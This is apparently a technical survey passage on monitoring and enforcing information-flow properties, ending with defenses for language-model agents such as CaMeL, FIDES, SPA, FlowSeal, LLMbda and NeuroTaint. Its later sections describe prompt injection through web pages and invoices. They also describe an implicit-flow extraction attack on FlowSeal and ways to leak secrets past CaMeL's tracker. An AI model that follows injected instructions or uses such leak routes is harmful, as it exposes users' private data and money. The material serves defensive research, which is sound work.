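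Data minimality requires every difference in an input to be able to change the output, which is almost the reverse of noninterference, where a secret must never change it. To report a violation of data minimality, a monitor therefore has to establish that switching input $k$ between $x$ and $y$ never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. This is a small noninterference claim, and as the previous section explained, testing cannot confirm such a claim when there are infinitely many inputs.

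The requirement quantifies over runs in the form "for all, for all, there exists, there exists". For any two runs with different values at position $k$, the system must have two runs that use those values at $k$, agree on all other inputs, and produce different outputs.

### A function that ignores one of its inputs

Let $g(x,y)=x$, where $x$ and $y$ can be any natural numbers. The function ignores its second input, so it is not data-minimal. Suppose a monitor sees the two runs

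$$g(1,1)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(1,2)=1$$

The second input was 1 in one run and 2 in the other, so the requirement holds only if these two values produce different outputs for some first input. A black-box monitor can't rule out that later runs will reveal such an input, for example if $(5,1)$ gives 5 and $(5,2)$ gives 6. More runs that agree do not help, because infinitely many first inputs always remain untested, so the monitor can never reject $g$.

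A monitor that is given $g$ can reject it after these two runs. The inputs $(x,1)$ and $(x,2)$ both give $x$, so no later run can supply the required difference. The two observed runs don't need to share their first input. The runs $g(1,2)=1$ and $g(3,4)=3$ would also be enough, because the monitor can work out that $g(x,2)=g(x,4)$ for every $x$.

A monitor with complete knowledge of $g$ still needs runs because Stucki and colleagues judge a system by the runs it actually makes. They let $\mathcal{S}$ contain every set of input-output pairs that $g$ could produce, including the empty set, which trivially meets the requirement. The two runs show that the program does receive two values it does not need to distinguish.

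### Why the monitor can reject a program but never approve one

Stucki and colleagues make four claims about distributed data minimality that seem to conflict:

- A black-box monitor cannot monitor it if the set of possible inputs is infinite.
- A white-box monitor can detect a violation if the program is not minimal.
- No algorithm can decide from the source code of every program whether the program is minimal.
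- A gray-box monitor that runs as an ordinary program can detect violations.

The black-box and white-box claims are compatible because they cover different sets of behaviours. A black-box monitor must allow for the behaviour that pairs every input with every output. That behaviour always meets the requirement, but no function can produce it, so a white-box monitor, which has access to the function, can rule it out.

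The undecidability result rules out an algorithm that decides every pair of values in every program. A gray-box monitor's task is easier because it only has to consider two particular values from the observed runs and determine whether some setting of the other inputs makes the program's outputs differ between them. It can also return "unknown" when the question is too hard.

The claim about gray-box monitors holds only for programs that the monitor's analysis tool can analyse well enough. The published proof shows that the monitor is sound, so every violation it reports is real. Strong monitorability also requires the tool to recognize at least one pair of inseparable values in the program. The soundness proof does not guarantee this, because it would hold even for a tool that always returned "unknown".

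Theorem 2 of the paper states when a definite verdict is possible, ignoring the difficulty of computing it. Distributed data minimality is semantically gray-box monitorable for $f$ if and only if $f$ is not distributed data-minimal or has finitely many possible inputs.

If there are finitely many inputs, the monitor can wait until it has observed them all, after which no new kind of run can appear. If there are infinitely many inputs and the program is not minimal, two runs with inseparable values are enough for a violation.

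The remaining case is a minimal program with infinitely many inputs, such as $f(x,y)=x+y$. After any number of runs, the next two can have first inputs that have not occurred before, for example $1000+1=1001$ and $2000+2=2002$. The requirement then calls for two runs with first inputs 1000 and 2000 and the same second input, which the record does not yet contain. If the system stopped there, its behaviour would violate the requirement, so the monitor cannot return "satisfied". It cannot return "violated" either, because later runs can still supply the missing pair. By then, other new inputs may have made further pairs necessary.

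This part of the theorem depends on the convention that any set of possible runs counts as a behaviour of the system. A mathematician can easily prove without a monitor that addition separates all pairs of numbers. But this is a static proof about the function, and no algorithm can find such a proof for every minimal program.

### A monitor for Java methods

Stucki and colleagues implemented their approach in a prototype called minion, which takes a Java method and a list of its runs. Minion uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular numbers. At each branch, the symbolic execution engine follows both sides and records the condition for taking each. The result is a formula that relates the method's output to its inputs.

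For every input position and every two values recorded there, minion then uses Z3 to check whether some setting of the other inputs makes the outputs differ. Z3 is a solver that searches for values meeting a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, or proves that there are none. If Z3 proves that no setting makes the outputs differ, minion reports a violation. If Z3 finds one that does, or stops without an answer, the pair provides no evidence of a violation. The tool therefore reports either "violated" or "unknown", never "satisfied". It also checks that each recorded output matches the code's output for the same inputs. If they don't match, the code is not an accurate model of the running program, and minion reports "unknown".

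Symbolic execution can also find the leak in the trigger program of the previous section. The formula for that program gives the output as $s$ if $p=K$ and 0 otherwise. A solver that looks for a public input that can produce two different outputs can get $p=K$ from the formula, without trying the public inputs one by one. This advantage would disappear if the program compared a cryptographic hash of $p$ with a stored value, because the solver would then have to invert the hash.

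#### The toll road

The paper's main example is a method that calculates the fee for a trip past three toll stations. Its inputs are the hour at which the car passes each station and the number of people in the car. In the code, the rate at a station is 90 from hour 9 to hour 17 and 70 at other times, although the paper's prose gives the expensive period as 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. A car with more than two people gets a 20% discount, which reduces the rates to 72 and 56. If $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the rates at the three stations, the fee is

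$$4\max(r_1,r_2)+7\max(r_2,r_3)$$

The first two recorded runs are:

| Hour at station 1 | Hour at station 2 | Hour at station 3 | People | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 770 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 616 |

After reading the second run, minion reports a violation. Hours 20 and 2 both have the cheaper rate, so swapping them at the first station never changes the fee, and the station did not need to send the exact hour.

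All four inputs changed between the two runs and the fees are different, so the outputs alone don't show the effect of the first hour. A black-box tester would have to repeat the trip with hours 20 and 2 for every combination of the other three inputs. With the source code, minion can work out the results of those trips without making them.

To meet the requirement, each station can send 0 for any cheap hour and 9 for any expensive one, and the number of people can be reduced to 1 or 3. Minion finds no violation in runs with these inputs. Some redundancy seems to remain, since with one person in the car, the hours 0, 9, 9 and the hours 9, 9, 9 both lead to a fee of 990. But the first station must still distinguish 0 from 9, because if the car passes the second station at a cheap hour, the first part of the fee is $4\times70=280$ for hour 0 and $4\times90=360$ for hour 9. Only someone who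 sees the data from both stations knows whether the difference matters, so minion reports these runs as a violation only if the user asks for the monolithic version.

#### What the evaluation found

The evaluation covered four Java methods: the toll program, a version with two stations, and the benchmark programs CreditApp and LoyaltyApp. Each set of inputs contained 100 runs. On an ordinary laptop, symbolic execution took 2 to 31 seconds per method. With random inputs, minion then found a violation in each method in under a second on average.

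The monitor returned "unknown" for inputs that each source had already minimized. This is the best possible result for a monitor that never reports that a program is compliant. It took longer to reach because no violation ended the search early, averaging between 17 and 51 seconds for the two toll programs and CreditApp. A faster mode, which compares only values from runs with the same output, took 14 to 30 seconds. That mode would not yet report a violation after the two toll runs in the table, because their fees differ.

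These results show that the method works on small programs with few branches. A practical drawback is that an organization that has minimized its data correctly gets the same verdict, "unknown", as one whose program is too complicated for the solver.

### Loops and approximate models

Loops are a common reason a program is too complicated for symbolic execution to cover fully. Stucki and colleagues give the example of a method that divides $x$ by $y$ by repeatedly subtracting $y$ and counting the subtractions. Symbolic execution cannot follow every possible number of repetitions one by one, because that number has no upper limit.

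One solution is to copy the body of the loop a fixed number of times. With two copies, the model is exact for $5\div2$, which takes two subtractions, but not for $7\div2$, which takes three. If a run needs more repetitions than the model contains, the model allows outputs that the real program would not produce. The solver may then find two different outputs where the program would give the same one, so minion can miss a violation. It can even fail to detect that a recorded output is wrong. Copying the loop more times reduces the problem but makes symbolic execution slower.

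A programmer can avoid the approximation by adding a loop invariant, a statement that remains true at every repetition. For the division method, the invariant is that

$$x=r+q\,y,\qquad r\ge 0$$

where $q$ is the number of subtractions so far and $r$ is what remains of $x$. When the loop stops, $r$ is also smaller than $y$, which determines the answer exactly. The cost is that somebody has to find and write down an invariant for each loop.

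A model that includes runs the real program doesn't have can make minion miss violations, but it can't make minion report false ones. To report a violation, minion must show that no setting of the other inputs separates two values. If the model contains no such setting despite its extra runs, neither does the real program. A model that left out some of the program's real runs could lead to false reports, because the missing runs might be the ones that separate the values.

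For noninterference, however, if no two runs conflict in a model with extra runs, no two runs of the real program conflict either, so the analyst can conclude that the program is secure. If the model does contain a conflicting pair, one of the two runs might be impossible in the real program, so she has to run the program to confirm the leak. Before relying on an approximate model, an analyst needs to know whether it may contain extra runs or lack real ones, and whether she wants to show that the requirement holds or that it is violated.

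### Using a model to correct a program while it runs

A model can also help enforce requirements. In *Gray-box runtime enforcement of hyperproperties*, Hsu, Oliveira da Costa and colleagues (2025) use a model to decide in advance which program steps an enforcer should block. Secure multi-execution, by contrast, runs extra copies of the program.

Their running example is a login page that loads an advertisement from an outside script. The script can attack the page by adding the user's password to the address of an image, so that the browser sends the password to the attacker's server when it requests the image. It can also change the address to which the page sends later requests.

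A form of observational determinism covers the password attack. It requires any two logins with the same username to lead to the same page content. The address attack needs a different requirement, because the legitimate address can vary and nobody has a list of legitimate addresses in advance. Hsu and colleagues require every address that the page uses to occur in at least one run without an advertisement. This is a "for every run there exists another" requirement, like non-inference. They cite a 2015 result by Ngo and others that black-box mechanisms can enforce a requirement only if a finite set of finite traces can show any violation of it. The address requirement does not meet this condition.

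#### What each level of knowledge allows

Hsu and colleagues define an enforcer as a function $E$ that turns a system $S$ into a new system $E(S)$. The enforcer is sound if $E(S)$ always meets the requirement, and precise if it changes nothing when $S$ already meets it. A white-box enforcer must work for one exactly specified system, a black-box enforcer for every conceivable system, and a gray-box enforcer for some class of systems in between.

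For the login page, a black-box enforcer could show every user the same fixed content. This is sound, because the content no longer depends on anything, but it isn't precise, because it also alters pages that were harmless. A better enforcer could keep recordings of earlier sessions and give each user the content from her recorded session. It then needs a rule for users who have no recording or whose recordings conflict. It can leave their sessions alone or replace the content with a fixed blank value. Hsu and colleagues work out when each rule succeeds:

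| Recordings available | Leaves doubtful sessions alone | Blanks doubtful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the program's sessions | precise but not sound | sound but not precise |
| All of the program's sessions | precise but not sound | sound and precise |
| Exactly one session for each user | sound and precise | sound and precise |

Complete recordings do not help an enforcer that leaves doubtful sessions alone. If the program leaks, the recordings conflict, so the enforcer lets the leak continue. One recording per user contains much less information, but it is enough for both rules because the enforcer can apply that single value every time. Soundness here means only that the content is the same at every login. If the recorded session was under attack, the enforcer would repeat the attacker's content.

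In this paper, "black-box" has a stricter meaning than in the previous section. It excludes secure multi-execution, because a black-box enforcer in this sense cannot control how the program runs.

#### How the tool constructs an enforcer

Hsu and colleagues derive these rules from a model of each program instead of writing them by hand. The model is a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. A user adds steps that represent possible interventions, such as skipping an assignment. The tool then reduces the model to what the enforcer can see while the program runs.

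Next, the tool selects which controllable steps to remove so that the remaining runs, taken together, meet the requirement. The removals must not leave the program stuck where it should have continued. Each step also has a weight, so that removing one of the program's original steps lowers a solution's score and removing an added intervention raises it. If the modelled program already meets the requirement, the highest-scoring solution removes all the interventions and leaves the program unchanged.

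The tool translates this problem into a quantified Boolean formula that is true if some choice of steps gives, for example, every run a matching run. The solver QuAbS then searches for a solution, which is the enforcer. The problem is PSPACE-complete for models without cycles, so it is probably infeasible for large models in the worst case. It is far harder for models with cycles.

On the login page, the enforcer compares each relevant step with the solution. If the advertisement tries to replace the address with one that never occurs without advertisements, the enforcer doesn't find that step in the solution, so it skips the assignment and the page keeps running. Label tracking would stop the program whenever an untrusted script supplied the address, even a correct one.

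#### Case studies and overheads

Enforcers were built for twelve combinations of JavaScript programs and requirements, with no program longer than 72 lines. In one case, an attacker could find out which social networks a user was logged into by watching how images loaded. In another, a navigation program was allowed to reveal a location only after the user had accepted cookies, and only in rounded form. A wallet program had to satisfy deniability, which here means that anything an observer sees must be compatible with at least two different secrets.

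Hsu and colleagues report overheads of 3.5% to 28.6%, but they calculate these as shares of the running time with the enforcer. Compared with the running time of the original program, the same measurements give a slowdown of about 3.7% to 40%. The table uses this second calculation:

| Program | Requirement | Lines of code | Time to construct the enforcer | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login page | same content for the same username | 27 | 217 s | 30% |
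| Login page | address also occurs without advertisements | 27 | 156 s | 40% |
| Social networks, second version | image loading hides login status | 58 | 515 s | 40% |
| Navigation | release only the permitted location data | 48 | 39 s | 17% |
| Wallet | deniability | 35 | 4 s | 24% |
| Printer | no untrusted data in trusted operations | 64 | 290 s | 4% |

The slowdown depends mainly on how often the program changes a variable that the enforcer controls. The login page does this often, while most of the printer program's work does not involve the requirement.

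Hsu and colleagues believe that their enforcers have much less overhead than secure multi-execution, but they could not get existing implementations to run for a comparison. Devriese and Piessens's measurements support this only for copies that run one after the other. When the copies ran in parallel, the slowdown was in much the same range as that of Hsu and colleagues' enforcers, though the copies needed more memory. The two studies used different programs and computers, so the figures do not show which method has less overhead. The clearer advantage of the model-based method is that it can enforce "there exists" requirements, for which secure multi-execution would be too strict.

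The paper also includes a white-box test, in which a user moves across a small map in three steps and reports her location to a navigation service, but wants to hide visits to places such as a hospital. The enforcer may report false locations, as long as they form a possible path on the map. Friends who have a key must still be able to tell when she visited a secret place, but an eavesdropper who knows everything except the key must not. The model had 39 states and 54 steps, and the solver found a solution with two keys in 16 seconds.

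The map was a complete model of the possible movements, but the models of the JavaScript programs were approximate. The authors built them with ExpoSE, a tool that explores a program's paths by symbolic execution. Their soundness theorem applies only if the real program matches the model in everything the enforcer can see, with the possible interventions included. If ExpoSE misses a path, the theorem gives no guarantee for the real program. Extra paths in the model can also cause failures. The authors describe an enforcer that relies on a step that exists only in the model, which leaves the real program stuck before it can return a result.

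Neither minion nor these enforcers handle probabilities. Stucki and colleagues treat the program as a function with one output for each input. Hsu and colleagues suggest probabilistic enforcers as a safety net for systems with AI components, but leave them to future work.

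## Tracking information inside programs and around language models

An analyst who has a program's source code can sometimes prove noninterference without comparing runs. If she can show that no instruction passes the secret, or anything that depends on it, to the public output, then changing the secret cannot change that output.

A secret can reach the output in two ways. The instruction `public := secret` copies it, which is an explicit flow. The following instruction copies nothing:

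```
if secret then x := 1
```

But if `x` starts at 0 and the secret is either 0 or 1, `x` ends up equal to the secret. This is an implicit flow, because the information passes through the decision to run the assignment. *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (Russo and Sabelfeld, 2010) showed that implicit flows limit what a monitoring program can detect from a single run.

### Security type systems

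A security type system labels each variable secret or public and checks every instruction before the program runs. Compilers check ordinary types similarly, for example when they refuse to multiply a number by a word. Volpano, Smith and Irvine proved in 1996 that every program that passes such a check satisfies noninterference.

To catch implicit flows, the checker also keeps a level for its current position in the program, called *pc* for "program counter". The *pc* is public at the start and becomes secret inside any branch or loop whose condition depends on a secret. The main rules are:

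| Instruction | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | gives `x` the higher of the level of `e` and the *pc* |
| `if e then A else B` | checks both `A` and `B` with the *pc* raised to the level of `e`, then gives each variable the higher of its two resulting levels |
| public output of `e` | accepts it only if both `e` and the *pc* are public |

Consider this program:

```
x := 0
if secret then x := 1
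print(x)
```

After the first line, `x` is public. Inside the branch the *pc* is secret, so `x` becomes secret there. If the program skips the branch, `x` stays public. The checker keeps the higher of the two levels, so `x` is secret at the last line and the checker rejects the program. One pass through the code is enough because the checker examines both paths whatever the secret is.

The rules also reject some harmless programs. If both branches assign 1 to `x`, the program always prints 1, but the checker still marks `x` as secret because the assignments depend on a secret condition.

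The rules in the table follow a system by Hunt and Sands in which a variable's level can change as the program proceeds. Older systems fix each variable's level in advance. Russo and Sabelfeld illustrate the difference with the program `secret := 0; if secret then public := 1`. This program leaks nothing because its first instruction overwrites the secret with a constant. A system with fixed levels still rejects it, while Hunt and Sands's system accepts it because the first assignment changes the level of `secret` to public.

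### Self-composition

Self-composition also works from the code, but it keeps the comparison of two runs. The analyst makes a second copy of the program with new variable names, gives both copies the same public input, and adds a check that their public outputs agree:

```
x1 := 0;  if secret1 then x1 := 1
x2 := 0;  if secret2 then x2 := 1
assert x1 == x2
```

Each run of the combined program contains two runs of the original. If the original is deterministic and always halts, it satisfies noninterference exactly when the assertion never fails. Existing verifiers can check this. In this example, a verifier would report that the assertion fails for secrets 1 and 0, and the analyst can confirm the leak by running the original program with both. If both branches assign 1, a verifier can prove that the assertion always holds, so self-composition accepts the harmless program that the type system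 rejects.

The verifier does more work than a type checker because it reasons about values as well as levels. Suppose a program runs a complicated loop on public data and never uses a secret. A type checker accepts it immediately. If the two copies run one after the other, the verifier may have to work out exactly what the loop computes to show that both copies get the same result. The proof is easier if the copies go through the loop together, because the verifier only has to show that matching variables stay equal. This works less well when a secret affects how many times the loop repeats.

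Robust declassification needs four copies. Generalized noninterference does not fit this method, because it is not $k$-safety for any $k$.

### Tracking labels while the program runs

Label tracking applies similar rules while the program runs. Every value carries a label, and the tracker blocks values labeled secret from public outputs. This helps when only part of a program is unsafe. If a program prints a secret in a debugging mode that nobody uses, a type system rejects the whole program, but a tracker lets ordinary runs continue. A tracker can also handle code that the program generates as it runs.

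Sabelfeld and Russo, in *From dynamic to static and back*, proved that if each variable has a fixed security level, tracking and a type system can both guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference for a simple language. The tracker stops the program when it is about to assign to a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. With `if secret then public := 1`, it stops the run if the secret is 1 and lets it finish if the secret is 0. Someone who notices the stop can infer the secret, but the termination-insensitive definition ignores this channel.

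If levels can change during a run, a simple tracker can miss a leak completely. Russo and Sabelfeld give an example, shown here with a public output at the end:

```
public := 1; temp := 0
if secret then temp := 1
if temp != 1 then public := 0
print(public)
```

The tracker relabels a variable whenever the program assigns to it:

| Line | If the secret is 1 | If the secret is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both variables have public labels | both variables have public labels |
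| 2 | `temp` becomes 1 and gets a secret label | the program skips the assignment, so `temp` keeps its public label |
| 3 | the program skips the assignment, so `public` stays 1 with a public label | `temp` has a public label, so `public` becomes 0 with a public label |
| 4 | prints 1 | prints 0 |

The program prints its secret, and the tracker allows both runs. When the secret is 0, `temp` stays 0, which shows that the assignment on line 2 did not happen. But the tracker changes labels only when an assignment happens, so it leaves `temp` public. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, call such a variable "partially-leaked", because it holds private data but its label depends on which branch the program took.

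A tracker can prevent this leak by stopping any run that is about to change a public variable inside a secret branch, as with fixed levels. Austin and Flanagan call this the no-sensitive-upgrade check. It stops the program above at line 2 if the secret is 1. It also stops a harmless program that sets `temp` in the same way but never uses it again.

### Why watching one branch is not enough

Russo and Sabelfeld proved that this tradeoff applies to every purely dynamic tracker, meaning one whose decisions do not depend on instructions later in the program or on the contents of branches that the run does not take. Every such tracker that guarantees termination-insensitive noninterference must change at least one run of some program that Hunt and Sands's type system accepts.

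To see why, suppose a purely dynamic tracker leaves all those accepted programs unchanged, and compare the leaking program with two harmless variants.

The first variant replaces `public := 0` on line 3 with an instruction that does nothing. It always prints 1, and the type system accepts it. When the secret is 1, the leaking program skips the branch on line 3, so the tracker cannot distinguish it from the variant and has to let it print 1.

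The other variant replaces `temp := 1` on line 2 with an instruction that does nothing. This variant always prints 0, and the type system accepts it too. When the secret is 0, the leaking program skips the branch on line 2, so the tracker has to let it print 0. The tracker therefore allows the leaking program to print its secret in both cases.

A hybrid tracker solves this problem by also analyzing the code of the branch that the run skips. At each secret condition, it labels as secret every variable that either branch could change. In the leaking program, `temp` therefore becomes secret whether the condition on line 2 is true or false. This makes the condition on line 3 secret, so `public` becomes secret too, and the tracker blocks the output in both runs. Russo and Sabelfeld prove that hybrid trackers can be secure while accepting more programs than the type system. Secure multi-execution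 avoids the problem because the copy of the program that produces the public output never receives the secret.

### Labels around a language model

These methods all depend on code that shows which data affect which results, but the code of a language model does not show this in a useful way. It performs the same kinds of arithmetic on every text, and each input word can contribute to every later output word. A security type system would classify every output as dependent on every input. Developers therefore usually treat the model as a single step and give its output the strictest label among its inputs.

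For language-model agents, they usually track trust as well as secrecy. The main threat is prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions and the model follows them instead of treating them as data. To prevent this, untrusted data must not influence actions such as payments. This is noninterference with untrusted data in the role of the secret and the payment in the role of the public output. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, combine the labels of two inputs by keeping the higher secrecy level $c$ and the lower trust level $i$. If the levels form a simple scale, the rule is

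$$(c_1,i_1)\sqcup(c_2,i_2)=\big(\max(c_1,c_2),\ \min(i_1,i_2)\big)$$

A summary of a private memo and an untrusted web page is therefore both private and untrusted.

In a long conversation, these labels spread until the agent can do very little. Suppose an assistant may email outsiders only if the conversation is public, and may make payments only if it is trusted:

| User's request | Label of the conversation afterwards | Result |
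|---|---|---|
| Read today's calendar | private, trusted | allowed |
| Email "thank you" to the plumber | private, trusted | blocked because the conversation is private |
| Look up the weather online | private, untrusted | allowed |
| Pay 900 to the landlord's account | private, untrusted | blocked because the conversation is untrusted |

The model had read the calendar before writing the thank-you message, so the calendar could have influenced the message even though nothing from it appears there. The model had also read the weather page before making the payment, so the page could have influenced the payment even though the user supplied the payment details herself.

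### How CaMeL, FIDES and SPA limit the spread

An agent can keep labels from spreading by not putting unrelated data in the same conversation. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models, following a pattern that Simon Willison proposed. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program without ever reading untrusted data. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads emails and web pages and can only return values to the program.

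In the example above, the program would keep the calendar and the message to the plumber in separate variables, so the calendar's label would not affect the message. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a separate policy for each tool. Girrens and Wang note that its security therefore depends on people writing all the policies correctly.

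Manuel Costa and colleagues introduced FIDES the same year. It also separates a planning model from a quarantined one, and the planning model continues to choose actions as results arrive. FIDES keeps one label for everything the planning model has read, and checks each tool call against that label and the labels of the call's arguments.

An optional exception in FIDES lets the agent use untrusted data that has only a few possible values, such as "yes" or "no". A choice among $n$ values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so an attacker who controls a choice among eight categories can pass on at most three bits. Costa and colleagues left this exception off in their evaluation. FIDES does not track secrets through implicit flows.

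SPA is closer to a security type system. The planning model writes a complete plan before the agent uses any tool, in a small language with six kinds of steps. A checker then applies the secrecy and trust rules to the whole plan, including both branches of every condition. The leak through `temp` can't occur in these plans, because a step can't change an existing variable and variables created inside a branch disappear when the branch ends. If the checker finds a forbidden flow, SPA rejects the plan and does not ask the model for another one.

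SPA also keeps labels on results that it saves for later requests. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent to save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker wrote the account number on the invoice, the number is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday. When the agent plans the payment, the model is given only a description of the saved invoice, so it cannot follow instructions hidden in the invoice's text.

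Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and hides malicious instructions in some of the data. They also tested it on a longer version they made, with several requests in a row. Under one type of attack, SPA's label checks reduced the attack success rate to zero on the original benchmark and 0.2% on the longer version. But the checks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the longer version.

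The main reason is that many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information. To pay an invoice, for example, the agent needs the account number printed on the invoice. Separate variables stop the weather from affecting the rent, but they do not help when a payment depends on an untrusted document.

Declassification can recover some of the lost function. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system designed to protect private records. FlowSeal intercepts every attempt to write or share data. When necessary, a separate model call compares the proposed output with the protected records and decides whether to release it. This call excludes the agent's conversation, so an attacker cannot use the conversation to influence the decision.

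One attack tested against FlowSeal uses an implicit flow. The attacker gives the agent a list of real and invented records, asks it to delete the errors, and learns which records are real from the ones it refuses to delete. In a test with live Gmail and Notion services, this attack revealed 34.7% of the protected items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. Across all tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items, and agents using it completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best competing defence. These results depend on a language model correctly judging whether an output reveals a protected record, so they are weaker than a proof of noninterference.

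### The LLMbda calculus

CaMeL's tracker has the flaw that Russo and Sabelfeld described in 2010. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows this with a program that emails an outsider if a customer's balance is above a threshold. CaMeL blocks the direct version because the condition is secret. But the program can first store the comparison's result in a variable called `rich`, using two conditions as in the `temp` example. If the balance is above the threshold, the program skips the instruction `rich = False`, so CaMeL never labels `rich` as secret and the email goes out.

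CaMeL also leaks information when it retries failed programs, because the retry loop is ordinary Python code outside the tracker. Whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts can extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, the small programming language from the first section, to track information through the whole agent, including its retry loops and any code the model writes. Each conversation's label combines the labels of all the messages sent to it. A program can copy a conversation for one task and then discard the copy, or clear the conversation and start again. This lets a programmer separate trusted and untrusted data without using a fixed pair of models.

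The instruction `if secret then x := 1` has an equivalent in conversations with a language model. In one example, a program asks a model to remember that $x$ is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set $x$ to true. The interpreter stops the program before it sends the second message, because code inside a branch that depends on a secret may not add messages to a public conversation.

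#### The noninterference theorem

The theorem compares two starting situations that differ only in data the observer may not see. For each result $q$ that the observer can distinguish, let $\mu(q)$ be the probability that the program finishes with $q$ in one situation, and let $\nu(q)$ be the probability in the other. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because the program might not finish. Garby and colleagues prove that some set of probabilities with a total of at most 1 is at least as large as both $\mu$ and $\nu$ for every result. This is equivalent to

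$$\sum_q \max\big(\mu(q),\nu(q)\big)\le 1$$

If the program always finishes, $\mu$ and $\nu$ both add up to 1, so they must be identical. This is ordinary probabilistic noninterference. Otherwise, the difference between them is limited by the probabilities $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ that the program does not finish:

$$\frac12\sum_q|\mu(q)-\nu(q)|\ \le\ \frac{d_\mu+d_\nu}{2}$$

This limit can still allow a large leak. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin, prints the result if it matches a secret bit, and otherwise runs forever. It prints 0 half the time if the secret is 0, and prints 1 half the time if the secret is 1. The sum in the theorem is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, so the program is within the limit, but anyone who sees an output learns the secret. A run that the tracker stops also counts as unfinished, so the guarantee is weakest for agents that often break the rules.

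The proof uses an imaginary version of the program that skips any computation whose label becomes secret and uses an empty value instead. This version behaves identically in both situations because it never uses the data that differ. It also produces each observable result at least as often as the real program does. Its probabilities are therefore the common upper limit that the theorem requires.

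The theorem assumes that the model draws each response from a distribution that depends only on the current conversation. This would be false if a provider's model used information from other conversations. A separate theorem shows that the interpreter follows the definition of the language. It also assumes that the draws are independent and that the model always returns a response. Neither theorem assumes that the model is honest or resists prompt injection. The observer sees the final conversation and result but cannot measure time. The input data must be labelled correctly at the start. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

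The language also has an `endorse` instruction, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. Using it provably cannot reveal secrets, but it gives up part of the protection against untrusted data.

#### Tests on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues used the language to build an agent called Randori and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each. Randori first practises on invented data and corrects any errors in its program there, so that error messages from real data don't affect the final version. The table shows how many attempts succeeded when there was no attack:

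| Agent | Label checks | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | on | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| CaMeL | off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL | on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

With only 16 tasks, the differences between Randori and CaMeL without checks are well within the margin of error. Turning on CaMeL's checks causes a larger drop. Randori loses less partly because the model is allowed to use `endorse` in the program it writes before the agent reads any outside data. Without `endorse`, Randori's successes with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26.

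Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models. The theorem does not rule out such failures, because `endorse` allows some untrusted data to influence trusted actions. CaMeL running GPT-5.2 resisted 239 of 240 attacks even with its label checks off. Separating CaMeL's two models was therefore enough to stop almost every attack, so this test is a poor measure of how much security the label checks add.

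### Inferring influence from an agent's logs

The labels in these systems record which data could have influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which is designed to identify the data that actually did. After a run, it searches the agent's log, including the model's recorded reasoning, for links between untrusted sources and sensitive actions such as sending an email. It also saves labels with the agent's stored memories, so it can link an action to a document the agent read several days earlier.

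NeuroTaint first looks for explicit flows. It adds a unique marker to each source where possible and checks whether the marker appears in the action. It then looks for overlapping text and for passages with a similar meaning.

If NeuroTaint finds no match, it checks for an implicit flow. It gives a language model the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks whether the agent would still have taken the same action. The model's answer is a prediction, so running the agent again several times with the neutral text would give stronger evidence.

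#### The comparison on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues created TaintBench to compare NeuroTaint with FIDES. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data is supposed to influence a sensitive action in half of the scenarios but not in the rest. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini and ran each scenario five times. Each detector's final answer was the one it gave in most of those runs.

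| Detector | Flows detected, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 50.5% | 54.0% |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real flows that the detector found. The 200 scenarios with a flow need different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence needed to detect the flow | Scenarios | NeuroTaint detected | FIDES detected |
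|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Overlapping text | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Similar passage in a long document | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Effect of removing the source | 40 | 37 | 17 |

FIDES raised an alarm about as often when there was no flow as when there was one. Its false alarms occur mostly because it has to block actions before they happen. It cannot wait for evidence that the model used the untrusted data, so it treats a possible influence as a real one.

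FIDES's missed flows are harder to explain, because a system that labels everything the planning model has read should raise too many alarms, not too few. Some of the missed flows crossed from one session to another, and FIDES's labels did not carry over. But 40 of the 92 missed flows came from four frameworks in which FIDES never raised an alarm.

Cai and colleagues also say FIDES misses cases where a poisoned search result makes an agent choose a different tool. But as Girrens and Wang describe it, FIDES adds the search result's label to the planning model's label and checks every later tool call against the combined label, so it should be able to block such a call. The low recall may therefore be partly due to how Cai and colleagues connected FIDES to the benchmark.

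The comparison measures how well each system detects flows in recorded runs, not what each can guarantee. FIDES can block an email before the agent sends it, and Costa and colleagues proved a noninterference theorem for its specific agent loop. NeuroTaint reports the email after it has been sent, and no theorem limits which flows it can miss.

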